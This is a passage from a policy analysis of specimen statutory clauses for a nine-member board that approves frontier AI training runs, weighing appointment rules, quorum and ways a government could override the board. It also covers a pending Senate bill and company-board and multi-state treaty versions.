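> 8. **Money and scope.** No official may spend public money on a covered step that the Board has not approved. The Board decides which runs and models this Act covers.
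> 9. **Access and records.** An approval is valid only if every member in office had access to the full safety case. The Board publishes every vote, vacancy and refusal of access within two days.
> 10. **Amendment.** A later law changes these clauses only if it names this Act. Any seat that a later law adds stays empty until the February after the next presidential election.
> 11. **Review.** Three years after the first members take office, and every four years after that, the leaders of both parties in each chamber appoint a panel to review these clauses. Both chambers vote on its proposals within 90 days. If they pass nothing, the clauses stay in force.

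| Clause | Tool | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seats | Fixed number | The board cannot grow without a new law |
| 2. Appointment | Senate consent and a party limit | Four members from outside the president's party can block every run |
| 3. Terms | Staggered single terms | One president fills six of the nine seats in a full four-year term |
| 4. First members | Split first cohort and a lottery | Either party can delay the project by refusing to fill a seat |
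| 5. Approval and quorum | Supermajority, counted in seats | Four empty seats stop the project |
| 6. Holdover | Time-limited holdover | A government can keep a member it likes for an extra year |
| 7. Fallback | Replacements confirmed in advance | The Senate must confirm 18 people from a small pool of experts |
| 8. Money and scope | Congress's control of spending | The board gains power over its own remit |
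| 9. Access and records | Approval fails if anyone lacks access | More people see secret material |
| 10. Amendment | Express wording and a delay | Very little, but a new majority can cancel both |
| 11. Review | Scheduled vote without a sunset clause | A bad rule can outlast the review |

Most of the protection comes from combining the party limit with the number of votes needed. The president's party can hold at most five seats and approval takes six votes, so that party cannot approve a run alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that a supermajority rule has this effect on any commission where the president's party has a bare majority.

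The party limit is the weaker of the two. People can leave a party easily, and a president could nominate an independent who shares his views. A president could also challenge the limit in court. According to the official summary of the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". Under the same passage, the Senate may still reject the people he prefers.

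A random draw would be a better fallback than alternates, but the Constitution probably rules it out for this board. With alternates, the president nominates the replacement and the Senate confirms them before a seat opens. Courts would probably accept this, though it appears untested for a board with so much power. To help find 18 candidates, the statute could have the National Academy of Sciences keep a list of qualified people for the president to consider, as Hastings-Woodhouse says it does for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

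Because that board lost access to information as its seats emptied, clause 5 lets a single member demand documents. Congressional leaders cannot appoint the board, but clause 11 lets them appoint the review panel because the panel only makes proposals. Clause 10 is weak because one Congress cannot bind the next. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court treated a similar requirement for express wording as a guide to interpretation that a later Congress could override, even by implication.

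### How a pending bill handles the same points

The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, does not fix the size of its proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Five officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, would each select "One of more members", presumably a slip for "one or more". The commerce secretary would also appoint outside experts, and the bill does not limit their number. The secretary could therefore change the board's majority at any time without a new law.

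The bill lets the board set its quorum in its bylaws, and decisions require a majority of those present and voting. Members serve terms of up to three years and can serve a second term. If a seat becomes vacant mid-term, the chair nominates a replacement and the other members vote on the nominee, so a majority can perpetuate itself.

The rule on secret information would also let the secretary remove members. Each member needs a security clearance, and the secretary decides whether to restrict anyone's access to classified material. A member whose access is restricted loses their seat. A government could use a rule like this to remove an opponent without calling it a dismissal. Clause 9 of the specimen makes this less tempting, because withholding the safety case from a member would invalidate the approval.

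Warner's bill is still reasonable for its purpose. His board would develop tests and best practices but could not refuse anything, so nobody would gain much by packing it. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as S. 5061, with the status "introduced". A later draft that let the board refuse a training run would first need to rewrite the membership section.

### Eight ways to override the board

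The times below are rough estimates. "A bill" means a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature.

| Move | Who must cooperate | How long it takes | What an observer would see | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the board | A bill, then a Senate majority to confirm the new members | Months for the bill, and up to about four years for the seats | A bill that names the Act, then a batch of nominations | Slows it, unless the bill cancels the delay |
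| Shrink the board | A bill | Months | A bill that abolishes seats as they fall empty | Approval still takes six votes, so shrinking alone gains nothing |
| Leave seats empty | The president alone, or a Senate majority alone | Up to three years after a term ends, or days if the president dismisses members and alternates | Published vacancies with no nominee | Stops approvals once fewer than six members remain |
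| Change who appoints | A bill, or the president alone if he only ignores the recommendations | Months for a bill, then as seats fall empty | A bill that puts the board under a department, or nominees whom the other party never recommended | Does not stop either version |
| Amend the amendment rule first | A bill, which can make the other changes too | No extra time | The words "notwithstanding" and the name of the Act | None |
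| Create a rival body | The president alone if it only advises, or a bill if it approves runs | Under a week, or months | A new charter, and safety cases going to the new body | The rival's approval does not release any money |
| Strip the board's powers | A bill, or either chamber if it only withholds the budget | Months, or until the next annual budget | A clause in a bill on another subject, or fewer cases reaching the board | Officials cannot narrow the board's remit, but Congress can |
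| Ignore the board | The president, the project's leaders and enough of its staff | Hours or days | Spending without a published approval, or reports from staff | Makes it unlawful and easier to prove |

A president who wanted to enlarge the board would currently need many votes from the other party. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Even if every Republican supported a bill to enlarge the board, it would need 16 Democratic senators and at least 42 Democratic representatives. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that some AI bills could probably get 60 Senate votes. But a bill to weaken oversight would have different supporters, and the 2028 election could change the numbers again.

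A majority that could pass such a bill could change "six" in clause 5 to "five" instead of adding seats, and the president's party could approve runs the same day. An observer should look for small changes to that number, perhaps in a long defence or spending bill. Requiring seven votes would leave a wider margin, but then three members could block any run.

Moving the board under a department is a less obvious way to change who appoints its members. The Constitution lets department heads appoint "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, without Senate confirmation. A bill that let a secretary review the board's decisions might turn its members into inferior officers. The secretary could then fill the seats alone, even though the board would still have nine members.

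Leaving seats empty would affect the specimen board differently from most agencies. After the president dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's last two Democrats, its Republican members could carry on the commission's work. If the specimen board's four members from outside the president's party were dismissed along with their alternates, the remaining five members could not approve anything.

The president would then need one more vote. He could nominate a sympathetic independent, and a simple majority of the Senate could confirm the nominee. In the new Senate, he would need every Republican, six Democrats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, but a Senate controlled by his own party could confirm the nominee in a few weeks. This is the draft's most serious weakness, and probably no ordinary statute can remove it.

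Conversely, people who want to stop the project altogether can use empty seats to do so. A Senate majority that rejected every nominee would eventually halt all training, however good the safety cases were. The holdover rule and the alternates give the two sides up to three years after each term ends to agree, but do not force them to.

### Moves that no composition clause stops

A government can make the board irrelevant without removing any of its nine members. The easiest way is to create a rival body. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the president announced the force in a social media post, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. He needed no vote in Congress, and the force's leaders already held other government posts. A similar group could review the project's safety cases and tell the public that the models were safe.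 The specimen board would still have the legal power to approve runs, but it might find it harder to refuse one that another official body had endorsed.

A law can also remove the board's power without mentioning the board. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that under Anthropic's draft bill the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a dangerous model. The bill would prohibit every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. No oversight board existed for Anthropic to target, and the clause presumably aims to give companies a single regulator. But if Congress had already created a board, the clause would remove its power to order a halt.

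Anthropic's approach has an advantage over a board, because the president cannot dismiss a federal judge or shorten a judge's term. But only the Commerce Department, which the president controls, can bring the request, so the model stays in use if the department does nothing. Under the specimen clauses, by contrast, a run cannot start without the board's approval. A drafter could combine the two by requiring the board's approval and letting a court enforce that requirement.

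The president could ignore the board without any new law if the project's leaders obeyed an order to start the run. Clause 8 is the main defence, because the Antideficiency Act already makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available. But prosecutions are practically unknown, the Justice Department answers to the president, and the president can issue pardons. The threat of prosecution would have to come mainly from a later administration.

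The project's staff are a more immediate obstacle. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run briefly, and expects the data centres to have no outside network connection, so even the president's order to halt would have to go through a designated person on site. A president who ignored the board would need that person to cooperate and nobody on the technical team to object strongly enough to stop the run. The president could replace anyone who objected, but this would take time and others would notice.

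Staff are also the people most likely to reveal an unapproved run. One existing protection for government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the timing and nature of AI risks may make such a danger hard to prove. If the statute makes every unapproved run unlawful, a contractor can report a breach of the law instead. Official audits would be slower, since the Defense Department's inspector general normally reports to Congress only twice a year.

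Wiblin sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress might attract enough votes to survive a veto. If so, Congress could pass these parts of the draft, which would expose an override, before it could establish the board itself. They would be useful on their own, though they could not stop a run.

### Changing the setting

A company board and a project run by several states can use some locks that a US statute cannot, but they lose others.

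| | Board under a US statute | Company board | Project run by several states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills the nine seats | The president and the Senate, with at most five members from one party | The company, a trust and an outside guarantor, three each | Each of nine founding states, one each |
| Dismissal | At will | Only for cause | Only for misconduct, after a court ruling |
| Fallback for an empty seat | An alternate already in place | A random draw from a list | A choice by the president of a named international court |
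| Changing the rules | An ordinary law | A shareholder supermajority and the board's consent | Two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders |
| Main obstacle to an unapproved run | The ban on spending | Contracts with computing suppliers | Shared keys and chip supplies |
| Main way around the board | Dismissals and a friendly Senate | Moving the work to another company | The host state taking over the data centres |

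### A company board

A company can give its oversight board stronger protection in several respects. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the executive branch, so it doesn't stop a company's charter from allowing dismissal only for cause. Delaware law also lets a charter give other people powers that directors normally hold, which could include a veto over training runs. The company can then write the appointment, removal and fallback clauses to suit its needs instead of following the Constitution's rules for federal officials.

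The party limit no longer makes sense, because the likely conflict is between the company and everyone else. With the seats split three ways, the company's appointees are three votes short of approval. They could get those votes from the trust's members, so the trust must not depend on the company for its membership. A limit on shares, loans and recent employment should apply to all nine seats. Otherwise, outside appointees could still have a financial reason to approve a run.

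The amendment clause changes the most, because a supermajority requirement can be binding under Delaware law. The charter should require a larger share of votes than the founders and their allies hold together, plus the board's consent. Stronger protection makes mistakes harder to fix, so the review should come sooner, perhaps every two years. The charter can also omit the delay for new seats, because a company has no presidential election to wait for.

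A private company doesn't normally spend public money on its training runs, so clause 8 needs a substitute. The company could agree with its suppliers of computing power that they will suspend service if it starts a covered run without the board's approval, which would give an outsider a practical way to stop the run. But some suppliers own shares in AI companies and might prefer not to suspend service, and the restriction wouldn't apply to a company with its own data centres.

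A company could transfer its model weights and staff to a subsidiary with a different board, which is equivalent to creating a rival body. The charter should therefore cover every company under the same control and require the oversight board's approval before anyone transfers the weights of a covered model. Observers might notice new company registrations, staff transfers or changes in supply contracts, though private companies can hide much of this.

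No charter protects board members from pressure from outside the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as its board reportedly prepared to remove him. Lau and colleagues report that he returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board directly. Nvidia's board is not an oversight board, and Trump may not have been the only reason for the reversal. But a president who can influence a company's chip exports or government contracts may be able to sway its board without changing who sits on it.

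### A project run by several states

For the project in Forethought's draft treaty, the simplest division is one board seat for each of the nine founders. The United States would keep its majority of equity votes on routine business but have only one of the nine votes on safety approvals. It might reject that arrangement, and a possible concession is to require the American member's vote for every approval, which would let the United States stop a run but not force one through.

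Requiring six votes still works well with this group of founders. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. If they voted together, they would be one vote short of approval, like the president's party under the US statute. A drafter who started with a different group of states should check for similar alliances before choosing the number of votes required.

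A board created by treaty has no Senate confirmation, and no president can dismiss all its members. The danger is instead that a government recalls its own member for voting against its wishes. The treaty should forbid such recalls and allow only a named court to remove members, and only for misconduct. It should also keep the single six-year term. If a founder leaves a seat empty for 60 days, the court's president should fill it from a list of experts. A different court should hear any dispute about that choice.

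The founders' voting rule replaces clause 10 and is binding under international law, though not in American courts. The treaty doesn't need to delay amendments until an election, because the founders hold elections in different years, but it does need a deadline for ratifying them.

If four founders withdrew and took their seats with them, the other five could never reach six votes, a problem that the statute does not have. The remaining founders should therefore have 60 days to fill a departing state's seat together, and the court's president would fill it if they did not. Automatically lowering the number of votes required would be simpler, but it would let a majority gain control by persuading cautious states to leave.

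The spending ban also becomes much weaker, because several governments fund the project and no single legislature controls all the money. Shared keys and control over chip supplies replace it. The host state could still seize the data centres it hosts, so the treaty should require the other founders to suspend chip deliveries if a training run starts without six votes. A fixed duty is safer than letting each government decide, because the host could offer some of them a private deal. Inspectors from the other founders would need to work at each site, because it is hard to tell an unapproved training run from ordinary use of a model by electricity use alone.
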